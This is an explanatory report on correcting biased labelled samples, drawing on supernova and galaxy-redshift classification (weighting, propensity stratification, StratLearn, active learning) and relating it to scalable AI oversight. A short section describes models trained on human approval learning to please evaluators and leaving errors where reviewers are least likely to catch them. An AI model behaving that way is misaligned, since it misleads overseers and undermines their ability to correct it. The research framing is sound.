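# Supervising models when only the easy cases carry trustworthy labels: what astronomy's remedies offer AI oversight

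## Why labels exist mainly for bright objects and easy questions

A supervised classifier learns to sort cases into classes from examples that people have already classified. It does best when those examples are a fair sample of the cases it will later have to sort. Often they are not, because classifying examples takes effort, and people spend that effort where it is likely to succeed. Astronomers who study exploding stars have trusted labels (ones reliable enough to train and test on) for many of the bright explosions but very few of the faint ones. People who oversee AI systems are in a similar position, because they can check answers to easy questions but need the model for the hard ones.

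Astronomy is a sensible place to begin because astronomers have simulated their version of the problem with every correct label known, which let them measure the damage it does.

### Spectra, light curves and type Ia supernovae

A supernova is the explosion of a star. The most important type here is Ia (read "one-A"), the thermonuclear explosion of a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a dead star. Type Ia supernovae all reach nearly the same peak luminosity, so astronomers can estimate how far away one is from its apparent brightness. *Testing ΛCDM versus dynamical dark energy in one year* (Truong, Aldering and colleagues, 2026) puts the uncertainty in distance at 18% from the raw brightness, and about 7% after a correction for colour and for how slowly the explosion fades. In the late 1990s, astronomers used such distances to discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Supernovae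 of other types are contaminants for this purpose. They are generally fainter, and including one by mistake puts a wrong distance into the calculation.

There are two ways to tell the types apart. A spectroscopic measurement splits the light into a detailed spectrum, which shows the brightness at each wavelength and the recognisable marks left by chemical elements. Type Ia can be identified conclusively this way because its spectrum has strong silicon features and lacks the hydrogen and helium lines of many other supernovae. A photometric measurement is an ordinary image taken through a few colour filters, known by letters such as g, r, i and z. Repeating it over weeks gives a light curve, which shows brightness over time in each filter. How fast the supernova brightens and fades, and its colours as it does, are good but inconclusive evidence of its type.

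Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, a logarithmic scale on which larger numbers mean fainter objects. A difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness, so a difference of two is a factor of about six. Redshift is the stretching of light by the expansion of the universe, and it increases with distance. Allam, Bahmanyar and colleagues (2018), in *The Photometric LSST Astronomical Time-series Classification Challenge (PLAsTiCC)*, a guide for non-astronomers to a later classification contest, put a redshift of 0.01 at 140 million light years and 0.5 at 5.1 billion. Redshift also moves light into redder filters and makes events appear slower, so an event at redshift 1 seems to last 1.8 times as long as the same event at 0.1. A distant type Ia supernova therefore differs from a near one in color and apparent duration as well as brightness.

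Spectra go mostly to bright objects because a spectrograph spreads light thinly over many wavelengths, so a spectrum needs a far longer exposure than an image taken through a filter. *How Low Can We Go?* (Fortino, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) notes that a good spectrum of a distant supernova may take an hour or more, while a camera records everything in its field at once. The same paper expects some 10 million supernovae from the ten-year survey of the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile. Hundreds of thousands of them will be type Ia. The largest follow-up programme now planned would deliver about 10,000 type Ia spectra in five years, and Truong and colleagues propose another that would take 7,500 spectra in one year. Most of the survey's supernovae will never have a spectrum. Those that do will not be a random sample, because a brighter explosion is more likely to yield a spectrum clean enough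 to use.

### The 2010 challenge

*Results from the Supernova Photometric Classification Challenge* (Kessler, Bassett and colleagues, 2010) describes a blind test of photometric classification that astronomers released in January 2010. They simulated the light curves a coming survey would record, with realistic weather and noise, and published about 18,000 of them. They revealed the supernova type for 1,256 of these, about 7%, and gave contestants until June to name the types of the others.

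The organisers did not pick the 1,256 at random. They imitated a 4-metre telescope able to take spectra down to magnitude 21.5 in the r filter, and an 8-metre telescope reaching 23.5 in the i filter. The chance of a spectrum was nearly constant for bright objects and then dropped quickly to zero at the limit. This changed the mix of types drastically. About 8% of all the explosions in the simulation were type Ia. Among those bright enough to enter the challenge at all, the share was about 29%. It was 70% among those with a spectrum and 26% among the rest. (The organisers had deliberately set the rate of other types high, but the pattern does not depend on that: in the simulated Rubin data of *A Fully Photometric Approach to Type Ia Supernova Cosmology* (2025), type Ia goes from 15% of all supernovae to nearly 50% of the detected ones.)

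Scoring used three quantities. Efficiency is the share of true type Ia that the classifier finds. Purity is the share of objects called Ia that really are Ia. The figure of merit multiplies efficiency by a harsher version of purity, in which each false positive counts three times:

figure of merit = (true Ia found ÷ all true Ia) × (true Ia found ÷ (true Ia found + 3 × false Ia))

Ten groups submitted 22 entries. Every entry did worse on the unconfirmed objects than on the confirmed ones, by tens of percent to nearly a factor of ten, depending on redshift. The best entry had an efficiency of 0.96 and a purity of 0.79 on the unconfirmed set, so about one in five of the objects it classified as Ia was something else. These values give a figure of merit of about 0.53.

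Part of that gap comes from the different proportions of types in the two sets. A contestant who called every object Ia would score about 0.44 on a set that is 70% Ia and about 0.10 on a set that is 26% Ia. The rest of the gap is a real loss of skill on faint objects. Kessler and colleagues partly blame the contestants, who had generally treated the confirmed objects as a random sample.

*Statistical Classification Techniques for Photometric Supernova Typing* (Newling, Varughese and colleagues, 2010) describes how that mistake affected one of the competing teams. The team's four methods included boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, and kernel density estimation, which compares how densely the known Ia and the known non-Ia cluster around a new object. Based on the labelled sample, the team expected boosting to do much better, but it scored 0.25 and kernel density estimation scored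 0.39. When the team later trained both on a random sample of the same size, boosting did better. Because the labelled sample was biased, the team had misjudged both how well boosting would perform and which method to choose.

Using a corrected version of the data, the same team measured how much testing within the labelled sample understated their error rate. At one setting of the density method, those tests indicated that fewer than 10% of non-Ia supernovae would be misclassified as Ia, but the true figure was 30%.

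The corrected version exists because the original simulation made many type Ia supernovae about 0.2 magnitudes too bright and some of the other types 10 to 25% too dim, which probably made the types easier to separate. The organisers fixed these errors after the contest and republished the data with the answers, and most later work uses this second release. Karpenka, Feroz and Hobson (2012), in *A simple and robust method for automated photometric classification of supernovae*, call it "quite different" from the first. Scores on the two releases are not comparable. Boosting, trained on the biased sample, fell from 0.25 on the original data to 0.15 on the corrected data.

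| | Original challenge | Corrected release |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled objects | 1,256 | about 1,100 |
| Unlabelled objects | about 17,000 | 20,216 |
| Type Ia among the labelled | 70% | 51% |
| Type Ia among the unlabelled | 26% | 23% |

### Three definitions and a worked example

Let x be what the classifier receives about a case, here the light curve, and let y be the true label. The distribution pₛ describes the labelled sample, and pₜ describes the target cases, which are the unlabelled ones the classifier will be used on.

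Covariate shift means that the inputs are distributed differently while the label given the input is not:

pₛ(x) ≠ pₜ(x), but pₛ(y | x) = pₜ(y | x)

Label shift means that the classes come in different proportions while each class looks the same:

pₛ(y) ≠ pₜ(y), but pₛ(x | y) = pₜ(x | y)

Overlap requires that every kind of target case had some chance of being labelled. Formally, if e(x) is the probability that a case with features x belongs to the labelled sample, then e(x) > 0 for every x that occurs among the target cases. *Stratified Learning* (Autenrieth, van Dyk and colleagues, 2021) relies on both covariate shift and overlap, and its method groups objects by e(x).

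Covariate shift holds if brightness alone determines which objects get a spectrum and brightness is part of x. A programming error in the original challenge broke this condition by giving a bright type Ia supernova a 40% chance of a spectrum and an equally bright supernova of another type only 30%. If half of the bright supernovae with a given light curve were type Ia, 57% of those with a spectrum would be Ia, compared with 46% of those without one. The same x would then have a different probability of being Ia in the two sets, and no one could detect the difference from the light curves alone.

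Label shift is the easier of the two to correct by hand. Suppose a classifier trained on the original confirmed sample gives an object a probability of 0.80 of being type Ia, or odds of 4 to 1. The sample was 70% Ia, so the odds before looking at the light curve were already 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. The light curve raised them by a factor of only 4/2.33 = 1.71. Among the unconfirmed objects, the starting odds are 0.26/0.74, or 0.35. Multiplying by 1.71 gives odds of 0.60, or a probability of about 0.38, so the object is probably not a type Ia.

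The correction is inexact because it assumes that faint type Ia supernovae look like bright ones. In the corrected release, Newling and colleagues found that 70% of the labelled type Ia supernovae were below redshift 0.6, compared with 20% of the unlabelled ones. Distant type Ia supernovae are redder, slower and noisier, so the factor of 1.71, which was learned mostly from nearby ones, may not apply to them. The 26% would also be unknown in a real survey.

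Under covariate shift, the probability of a label given the input does not change, so the original 0.80 was right and changing it to 0.38 would introduce an error. Whether covariate shift is the more accurate assumption depends on whether the classifier's input includes whatever governed the selection. One group in the 2010 challenge rescaled every light curve to the same peak brightness before classifying it, which removed the quantity that determined which objects got a spectrum. The same rescaled curve could then come from bright objects, which are mostly Ia, or from faint ones, which mostly are not, so the base rate does need adjusting.

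### The matching problem in AI oversight

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a similar problem in plans to have AI agents do the research on making AI systems safe. Some of that research is crisp, in the paper's terms. For example, a proof is either valid or invalid, and experts agree on which. Other parts are "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed", such as deciding what a set of safety tests on one model implies about its behaviour in situations too dangerous to try. Training on human approval does not solve this, because approval does not guarantee correctness on such tasks.

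Researchers see two ways forward. One is to train a model on tasks that people can supervise and rely on it to generalize to the others. Performance on hard cases after training only on labels for easy cases is called easy-to-hard generalization, and *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) notes that the evidence on it is divided. The other way is scalable oversight, a family of methods for training and checking AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably evaluate unaided, for instance by breaking a task into parts that they can evaluate.

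The comparison with astronomy is original to this report. A spectrum corresponds to a verified answer, telescope time to expert effort, and faintness to how hard an answer is for the evaluator to judge, rather than how hard it is for the model to produce. A theorem that is extremely hard to prove still counts as a bright object if a computer can check the proof. A short memo on whether a safety argument holds may be faint, even if the model wrote it easily.

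The analogy is imperfect in at least two ways. Astronomers measure the brightness of every supernova they detect, including those without a spectrum, so they know how far a target case lies from their labelled ones. AI researchers have no comparable measure of difficulty, and have used everything from human annotations to scores computed from the behaviour of models. Astronomers can also see when an object is too faint for its spectrum to be trusted, because the spectrum looks noisy, whereas a mistaken expert judgement can look exactly like a sound one.

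### Four questions that decide between the remedies

Four main responses to a biased labelled sample might carry over to AI oversight: correcting for the bias statistically, labelling better-chosen examples, making the training data resemble the target cases, and trusting a capable model to generalise.

Statistical correction can give more weight to the few faint objects in a labelled sample, but it cannot supply a kind of object that the sample lacks. The later contest that Allam and colleagues describe had 8,000 labelled objects and about 3.5 million unlabelled ones, some of which had no labelled counterpart. The hardest tasks given to an AI system may also have no labelled counterpart.

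The same labelling rule applies to near and distant supernovae, because a type Ia is a type Ia at any distance. With AI, the worry is that a model trained on easy answers learns to give answers that evaluators approve of. On easy questions those are also the correct answers, but on hard ones they may not be.

Astronomers can often get a label for a hard case, such as the type of a faint supernova, by booking a larger telescope. Active learning, in which the classifier selects the cases to label next, relies on someone being able to supply those labels. For some AI tasks, it is unclear whether any amount of expert time would be enough to produce them.

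Contestants in the 2010 supernova classification challenge learned of their errors because the organisers held the answers. Unlike supernovae, a model trained for human approval adapts to the people judging it, and Bowkis and colleagues expect its remaining mistakes to concentrate among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

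## Correcting the labelled sample by weighting or stratifying it

The easiest way to correct a biased labelled sample is to keep the labels and change how much each one counts. A supernova survey has spectra for too many bright objects and too few faint ones, so each faint object with a spectrum can represent many without one. This takes no extra telescope time, because the survey already measures the brightness and colour of the unlabelled objects. The correction is exact for any classifier if two conditions hold.

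### Why weighting works

Suppose that 90% of the labelled supernovae are bright and 10% are faint, while 30% of the target cases are bright and 70% are faint. A classifier gets 5% of bright objects wrong and 30% of faint ones. Its error rate is 7.5% on the labelled sample and 22.5% on the target cases. Now let each bright labelled object count 0.30/0.90 = 1/3 as much as before, and each faint one 0.70/0.10 = 7 times as much. The weighted error rate on the labelled sample becomes

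0.90 × 1/3 × 5% + 0.10 × 7 × 30% = 22.5%

This is the error rate on the target cases, and the calculation used none of their labels.

The factors 1/3 and 7 are importance weights. The importance weight of a case is the ratio of its probability in the target to its probability in the labelled sample:

w(x) = pₜ(x) / pₛ(x)

Let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss, a penalty for predicting f(x) when the true label is y. The target risk is the average loss over the target cases. Summing over all inputs and labels gives

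target risk = Σ pₜ(x) pₜ(y | x) ℓ(f(x), y)

= Σ pₜ(x) pₛ(y | x) ℓ(f(x), y)

= Σ w(x) pₛ(x) pₛ(y | x) ℓ(f(x), y)

= the average of w(x) ℓ(f(x), y) over the labelled distribution

In the second line, pₛ(y | x) replaces pₜ(y | x), which covariate shift allows. In the third line, pₜ(x) becomes w(x) pₛ(x), which requires overlap. If both conditions hold, a classifier that minimises the weighted loss on a large enough labelled sample also minimises the loss on the target cases. Autenrieth and colleagues trace this result to a 2000 paper by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira.

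It may seem odd that weighting changes anything. Under covariate shift, a given light curve has the same probability of being type Ia in both samples, so a perfectly flexible classifier with unlimited labels would learn that probability with or without weights. Weights matter when the classifier has to compromise. If someone fits a straight line to a curved relationship, the line will follow the curve closely where most of the data lie and miss it elsewhere. Weighting moves the good fit to where the target cases are. (Large neural networks, which can often fit every training case, have less need to compromise, and weights can have much less effect on them.)

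### Estimating the weights

In practice nobody knows pₛ or pₜ, so the weights have to be estimated from the data. Astronomers developed one popular method for galaxies, where the label is the galaxy's redshift. A spectrum gives the redshift precisely, while the galaxy's colours give it only roughly. Cosmologists often need only the distribution of redshifts in a large sample, not the redshift of each galaxy. If they estimate each redshift from colours, the errors distort that distribution.

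*Estimating the Redshift Distribution of Faint Galaxy Samples* (Lima, Cunha and colleagues, 2008) weights labelled galaxies to estimate the redshift distribution of a target sample, without estimating individual redshifts. It treats each galaxy as a point in a space with one axis for each filter, so that galaxies of similar brightness and colour lie close together. A labelled galaxy's weight depends on how densely target galaxies fill the space around it, compared with labelled ones. Suppose a ball around the galaxy is just large enough to hold five labelled galaxies. If it also holds 20 target galaxies, the weight is proportional to 20/5 = 4. If it holds 400, the weight is proportional to 80. The ball is small where labels are plentiful and larger where they are rare, which keeps the estimate stable in sparse regions. Adding up the weights in each redshift interval gives the distribution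 for the target sample.

The method mainly assumes that two samples with the same distribution of brightness and colour also have the same distribution of redshift. This is a form of covariate shift. Galaxies of one colour can lie at several redshifts, provided the mixture is the same in both samples. The labelled sample must cover the same range of brightness and colour as the target sample, at least sparsely, but need not otherwise resemble it. Lima and colleagues tested the method on 500,000 simulated galaxies and on a catalogue of 288,456 observed ones. When the labelled sample covered this range, the weights recovered the redshift distribution accurately, and typically better than a neural network that estimated redshifts one by one. A follow-up paper, *Estimating the Redshift Distribution of Photometric Galaxy Samples II* (2008), extended the weights to give a range of probable redshifts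 for each galaxy.

The same paper points out that the correction is easy when selection depends on brightness or colour, and much harder when it depends on whether a spectrum yielded a usable redshift. Spectra may fail more often at some redshifts than at others, in which case selection depends on the label itself.

Another way to obtain weights is to train a second classifier, whose only task is to tell labelled cases from unlabelled ones. Its output is an estimate of e(x), the probability of being labelled, which statisticians call the propensity score. By Bayes' theorem, pₛ(x) is proportional to e(x) p(x), and pₜ(x) is proportional to (1 − e(x)) p(x), where p(x) describes all the cases together. The unknown p(x) cancels in the ratio, leaving

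w(x) ≈ (nₛ / nₜ) × (1 − e(x)) / e(x)

where nₛ and nₜ are the numbers of labelled and target cases. A case with a propensity score of 0.20 gets a weight proportional to 4, and one with a score of 0.01 gets a weight proportional to 99.

Other methods fit the ratio pₜ/pₛ directly as a function of x. This avoids estimating two separate distributions, which is difficult when x has many components. KLIEP computes the weights that make the labelled distribution as close as possible to the target distribution, and uLSIF fits the ratio by least squares.

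### When a few labels carry most of the weight

The overlap condition requires only that pₛ(x) is above zero. A labelled sample can satisfy it and still be almost useless, as Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) show in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*. In one of their examples, the labelled and target cases follow bell curves with the same centre, but the standard deviation is 1 for the labelled cases and 10 for the target cases. Every possible value has some chance of appearing in the labelled sample, but the weight of a case at distance x from the centre is proportional to exp(x²/2 − x²/200), or exp(0.495x²). The most extreme of m labelled cases lies at a distance of roughly √(2 ln m), so its weight is about m^0.99 times that of a case at the centre, or about 930 times with 1,000 labels. The trained classifier will therefore depend heavily on which few extreme cases happened to be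 in the sample.

Weighting gives the right answer on average, but the answer from any one sample may be far off. Cortes and colleagues prove that how large the error is likely to be depends on the average squared weight. For two bell curves with the same centre, that average is finite only if the labelled sample's standard deviation is more than 1/√2 (about 71%) of the target's. In their experiment with points in a plane, the weighted classifier learned quickly when the labelled sample's spread was 0.75 times the target's, but at 0.3 times its error rate was close to 50% even with 5,000 labels.

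A common remedy is to cap the largest weights, but this brings back some of the original bias, and Cortes and colleagues warn that it does not always improve performance.

Errors in estimating the weights make things worse, because the largest weights are the most sensitive to errors in the propensity score. If a rare kind of case has a true propensity score of 0.002 but the estimate is 0.001, its weight doubles.

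### Grouping cases by propensity score

One reply to this objection is to use the propensity score to sort cases into groups, or strata, rather than to weight them. The idea comes from medical statistics. Doctors do not treat patients at random, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients is misleading. In 1983 Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin showed that a fair comparison is possible between patients who had the same probability of treatment, if the recorded characteristics include everything that affected both treatment and outcome.

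To see why this works for labels, take all the supernovae with a propensity score of exactly 0.20. They may have very different light curves, but for each kind of light curve, one in five has a spectrum. The labelled fifth therefore has the same mixture of light curves as the unlabelled four fifths. Under covariate shift, a given light curve also has the same probability of being type Ia in both. So within the group

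pₛ(x, y | e(x)) = pₜ(x, y | e(x))

and a classifier trained on the group's labelled members has learned from a fair sample of its unlabelled ones. It needs no weights. This result is exact under the same two conditions as weighting.

Too few cases share the same score, so each group covers a range of scores and the match is only approximate. Statisticians often use five groups because William Cochran calculated in 1968 that five remove at least 90% of the bias for many distributions.

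Revsbech, Trotta and van Dyk (2017), in *STACCATO*, applied the idea to the original data of the 2010 supernova challenge. They estimated propensity scores from redshift and apparent brightness, and sorted 17,330 supernovae by score into five groups of equal size. The three groups with the lowest scores had only 25 labelled objects in total. To fill these groups, the team added labelled objects from neighbouring groups and created synthetic light curves. They had already fitted each observed light curve with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes the range of smooth curves consistent with noisy measurements, and they drew the synthetic curves from that range. They then trained a separate random forest for each group, which classifies objects by combining the votes of many decision trees.

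They measured the results by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random type Ia supernova above a random supernova of another type. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Group | Labelled | Targets | AUC, uncorrected | AUC, grouped | AUC, grouped with synthetic curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest scores) | 947 | 2,519 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| 2 | 245 | 3,221 | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.989 |
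| 3 | 17 | 3,449 | 0.926 | 0.958 | 0.968 |
| 4 | 6 | 3,460 | 0.791 | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| 5 (lowest scores) | 2 | 3,464 | 0.636 | 0.709 | 0.842 |

The AUC over all the groups rose from 0.919 to 0.961, and the improvement came almost entirely from the groups with few labels. A classifier trained on a random sample of about the same size reached 0.977.

Revsbech and colleagues tuned STACCATO with labels that a real survey could not provide. They chose how much to borrow and how many curves to synthesise by testing the options against the true types of 1,500 target supernovae in each of five groups. This took 7,500 extra labels, about six times as many as in the training sample. The team acknowledges the problem and reports that the synthetic curves still helped without this tuning.

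### StratLearn on the supernova data

StratLearn needs neither the synthetic curves nor the extra labels. Autenrieth and colleagues, including two members of the STACCATO team, developed the method and used the corrected release of the challenge data.

1. They described each supernova by 102 features: 100 numbers that capture how similar its light curve is to the others, plus its redshift and its brightness.
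2. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple model for probabilities, to predict from all 102 features whether an object was in the labelled sample. Its output was the propensity score.
3. They sorted labelled and unlabelled objects together into five groups of equal size, from the highest scores to the lowest.
4. They trained a random forest on the labelled objects of a group and used it to classify the unlabelled objects of the same group. Where a group had too few labelled objects, they added some from another group.

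A random forest trained on the labelled sample without any correction had an AUC of 0.902 on the target cases, meaning it put 9.8% of pairs in the wrong order. The best simple use of weights, with the nearest-neighbour method, raised the AUC to 0.923 (7.7% of pairs in the wrong order), and stratifying with StratLearn raised it to 0.958 (4.2%). A forest trained on 1,102 objects chosen at random from the target cases reached 0.972 (2.8%). That is the best achievable with that many labels, but no real survey can have such a sample.

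The comparison was a reasonably thorough test of weighting. The team estimated weights in four ways and applied them in up to three. They resampled the training objects in proportion to their weights, used the weights only to choose the settings of the random forest, or did both. The best combination scored 0.924. KLIEP failed to produce usable weights at all, and some of the other versions did slightly worse than no correction. (Weighting also barely helped in a comparison on variable stars.)

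The choice of features for the propensity score strongly affected how well the labelled objects matched the targets. When the team grouped the same supernovae by redshift and brightness alone, as in STACCATO, type Ia made up 82% of the labelled objects in the second group and 24% of the targets. With all 102 features, the shares were 23% and 22%. Leaving out a feature that affects both selection and type can make these shares differ. Comparing them also helps check the correction, although in a real survey the true share among the targets is unknown.

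The make-up of the StratLearn groups explains why weighting did so poorly.

| Group | Labelled | Targets | Targets per label | Type Ia among labelled | Type Ia among targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 958 | 3,306 | 3.5 | 54% | 54% |
| 2 | 120 | 4,144 | 35 | 23% | 22% |
| 3 to 5 | 24 | 12,766 | 532 | 50% | 14% |

The last three groups contain 63% of the target cases and 2% of the labels. Weighting the labels to match the target cases would make one label in these groups count as much as 154 labels in the first group.

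The effective sample size puts a number on the loss. It is the number of equally weighted cases that would give an average as precise as the weighted one. If each case has the same variance σ², a weighted average has variance σ² Σw² / (Σw)², while a plain average of n cases has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Let every label in a group have the same weight, equal to the number of targets per label. The weights then add up to the number of target cases, 20,216. Their squares add up to

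958 × 3.45² + 120 × 34.5² + 24 × 532² ≈ 11,400 + 143,100 + 6,790,000 ≈ 6,945,000

and 20,216² / 6,945,000 is about 59. For the purpose of estimating an average over the target cases, 1,102 labels are worth about 59. Even this is generous, because weights also vary within each group, and any such variation lowers the figure. Nearly all of the loss comes from the 24 labels in the last three groups. If the astronomers wanted to classify only the first two groups, the effective sample size would be about 360.

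StratLearn avoids this loss because it counts all labels within a group equally, instead of multiplying one label's influence by 154. A small error in a propensity score usually leaves a case in the same group, whereas under weighting it could change the case's weight a great deal. Grouping does introduce some bias, because cases within a group are not identical, and the labelled ones may still be somewhat brighter than the targets. Autenrieth and colleagues describe this as accepting some bias in exchange for lower variance, and the exchange was clearly worthwhile on the supernova data.

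### Success beyond the labels

However, the 0.958 is not due to propensity scores alone. The third, fourth and fifth groups had 13, 7 and 4 labelled objects, too few to train on. The team pooled them with the 120 from the second group, so the classifier for 63% of the targets learned mostly from second-group objects. The proof that labelled and target cases match within a group does not apply here, so this part of the result is extrapolation.

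The original challenge data are an even clearer case. Their fifth group had 3,466 targets and no labelled objects, so that part of the data showed no sign of overlap. StratLearn still reached an overall AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.981 from a representative sample.

The most likely reason is how the organisers simulated the supernovae. They generated the type Ia light curves from two standard models, and the other types from 41 templates based on real supernovae with confirmed spectra. The faint objects came from the same models and templates as the bright ones, but differed in distance, noise and the filters in which their light appeared. A classifier that had learned a template from the brighter objects therefore had a good chance of recognising it among the faint ones. In a real survey, a classifier would not have this advantage with faint supernovae of a kind missing from the labelled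 sample.

The overall AUC can also be high when performance on the faintest objects is poor. Type Ia supernovae are much more common in the first group than in the last three, so a classifier that used only an object's group, and ranked the first group highest, would have an AUC of about 0.68. In the STACCATO results, the overall AUC was 0.961, but the AUC in the fifth group was 0.842.

An AI developer would depend on the same kind of extrapolation for hard tasks that have no labelled counterpart.

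Autenrieth and colleagues also tested StratLearn on two real data sets in which they deliberately violated the covariate shift assumption. In one, they predicted the quality scores of 1,599 red wines from the scores of 4,898 white wines and 11 chemical measurements, while hiding the wine's colour from the model. All the red wines fell into two of StratLearn's five groups, and one of these contained no white wines, so the team trained a linear model on only the 999 white wines in the other. The mean squared error fell from 1.024 to 0.715. In the second test, they predicted symptom scores for Parkinson's patients in their sixties from the scores of patients under 60, while hiding age from the model, and the error fell from 130.9 to 115.0. So the method can help even when its assumptions are not quite true, but in both tests, weights from a classifier trained to distinguish labelled from unlabelled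 examples did slightly better.

### Galaxy redshifts, where every group has labels

The two most detailed later tests of StratLearn are on galaxy redshifts, where labels are less scarce. These tests therefore come closer to meeting the theory's conditions, as the calculation above shows when applied to the published group sizes.

| | Supernovae, corrected release | Simulated galaxies, strongest bias | Simulated weak-lensing survey |
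|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 1,102 | 20,000 | 21,537 |
| Targets | 20,216 | 63,000 | 60,000 (one batch) |
| Labels in the emptiest group | 4 | 513 | 2,391 |
| Effective sample size | about 59 | about 4,900 | about 18,000 |

In *StratLearn-z*, Moretti, Autenrieth and colleagues (2025) selected labelled samples from 100,000 simulated galaxies, with four levels of bias towards bright objects, ranging from none to strong. They compared StratLearn with GPz, an established program that estimates redshifts with Gaussian processes. They ran GPz without grouping the data. Each figure below is an average over 15 repetitions.

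With no selection bias, the typical (root mean square) error was 0.058 for StratLearn and 0.084 for GPz. With strong bias, these errors were 0.082 and 0.153, respectively. The average error, which shows whether the estimates are too high or too low overall, went from 0.001 to 0.005 for StratLearn and from 0.004 to 0.038 for GPz. Under strong bias, StratLearn had large errors for 1.0% of galaxies, and GPz had them for 3.7%.

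StratLearn was ahead even when there was no bias to correct, so part of its lead must come from the models it used within the groups, as Moretti and colleagues acknowledge. A fairer measure of the benefit is how much each method deteriorated. The typical error rose by about 40% for StratLearn and 80% for GPz. But GPz gave a narrower range of probable redshifts for most galaxies and, except at high redshift, scored better on a measure that rewards a range for being both narrow and correct. The experiment also favoured StratLearn because the team selected galaxies by their brightness in one filter and included that brightness among the features, which guaranteed covariate shift.

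The other test concerns weak lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' shapes by the gravity of matter in front of them. Cosmologists use it to measure how strongly matter clusters. They divide the galaxies into slices by redshift and need to know the mean redshift of each slice to within about 0.01. The previous best method weighted the labelled galaxies to match the targets, using a self-organising map, a neural network that sorts galaxies into cells by colour.

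In *Improved Weak Lensing Photometric Redshift Calibration via StratLearn and Hierarchical Modeling*, Autenrieth, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested their alternative on simulations of a survey with about 12.5 million target galaxies, using 100 different labelled samples. They used StratLearn to estimate a range of probable redshifts for each galaxy, assigned the galaxy to its most probable slice, and combined the estimates in each slice into a mean. The average bias over five slices was 0.0052, compared with 0.0085 for the older method, and the largest bias in any slice was 0.0095 rather than 0.0147, which brought it just within the limit. The new method also kept about 18% more galaxies than the older one, which discarded those it could not calibrate well.

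The results varied slightly more from one labelled sample to another, with a scatter of 0.0067 instead of 0.0051. Stratifying had the opposite effect on the supernova data, where it reduced variance but added some bias. The team attributes the extra scatter to the new way of assigning galaxies to slices. When they kept the old slices and changed only the calibration, the average bias was 0.0131, worse than with the older method, so the improvement depends on the whole procedure and not on the propensity groups alone.

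The same team returned to weighting, using propensity scores, to recover the full shape of the redshift distribution in each slice of this survey. The weighted labels matched the true distribution more closely than the self-organising map did in four of the five slices, and about equally well in the other. The labelled galaxies covered the whole range of the targets, and no small set of them had to represent most of the sample.

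## Collecting new labels where the classifier is weakest

Weighting and stratifying use only the labels that astronomers already have. The alternative is to collect new labels where the sample is thinnest. Richards, Starr and colleagues (2011) argued for this in *Active Learning to Overcome Sample Selection Bias*, using variable stars (stars whose brightness changes over time).

Richards et al. (2012) wanted to sort 50,124 stars from the All Sky Automated Survey (ASAS) into 25 classes. They trained a random forest on 1,542 well-studied, labelled stars from two other surveys. The model used 64 features of each star's light curve, including the period (the length of one cycle) and the amplitude (how much the brightness changes). The labelled sample had few or no stars with short periods and large amplitudes, or with long periods and moderate amplitudes, but ASAS had many of both.

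The forest put 9,109 of the ASAS stars, or 18%, in a rare class called double-mode RR Lyrae. In another survey's catalogue, only 91 of 16,836 RR Lyrae stars were double-mode. These stars pulsate with two periods at once, so their measurements look scattered when astronomers plot them against a single period. The ASAS measurements also looked scattered, because the survey was less precise. So when a noisy star was unlike any of the labelled ones, its nearest match was often a double-mode RR Lyrae. Weighting cannot correct this mistake, because it needs at least a few labelled stars from other classes that look like the noisy ones.

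Active learning uses the classifier to choose which cases to label next. The classifier trains on the labelled sample and makes predictions for the unlabelled cases. A rule then selects one or more of those cases, someone finds out their true labels, and the cycle repeats with the enlarged sample.

### Rules for choosing the next case

The simplest rule is uncertainty sampling, which selects the case whose predicted class is least certain. With two classes, this is the case with a predicted probability closest to 0.5. In AI oversight, the counterpart is to send a model's most doubtful outputs to trusted reviewers. However, the least certain case may be an oddity whose label doesn't help classify any others.

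Richards and colleagues proposed two rules that also consider how many other cases a label would help with. Both use a random forest to measure how similar two stars are. Each tree in the forest sorts a star through a series of yes-or-no questions until the star reaches an end point, or leaf, and the tree treats all stars in the same leaf alike. Let ρ(x, t) be the share of trees in which stars x and t reach the same leaf. It is near 1 if few trees separate the two stars and 0 if every tree does.

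The first rule selects the unlabelled star x with the highest value of

(average of ρ(x, t) over the target cases t) ÷ (average of ρ(x, l) over the labelled cases l)

This ratio estimates the importance weight, and its purpose here is to help choose which star to label next. A very high ratio is a problem for weighting, but here it identifies a star worth labelling.

The second rule estimates how much a new label would change the forest's predictions. Suppose a leaf has n labelled stars, and a share p of them belong to one class. If a new star in that leaf turns out to belong to the same class, the share becomes (np + 1)/(n + 1), which is an increase of (1 − p)/(n + 1). The prediction for every unlabelled star in the leaf changes by the same amount. A label therefore has a large effect where labelled stars are few, predictions are unsure and unlabelled stars are many. Adding up the changes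 over all the target cases gives

Σ ρ(x, t) (1 − highest class probability for t) ÷ (1 + Σ ρ(x, l))

where the first sum is over target cases and the second over labelled ones. Nobody knows the new star's class in advance, so the formula uses a lower bound on the change. It also assumes that the new star leaves the structure of the trees as it was.

Four invented groups of stars show how the rules differ. For simplicity, every star shares a leaf with all the others in its group and with no star outside it. The first score is the number of targets per label, which gives the same ranking as the full formula.

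| Group | Labelled | Targets | Probability of likeliest class | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 200 | 0.50 | 100 | 33 |
| B | 50 | 200 | 0.50 | 4 | 2.0 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| D | 20 | 200 | 0.95 | 10 | 0.5 |

Uncertainty sampling ranks A, B and C equally. The other two rules both rank A far ahead. The first of these ranks D second because D has few labels for its size, while the second ranks D last because the forest already classifies its stars confidently.

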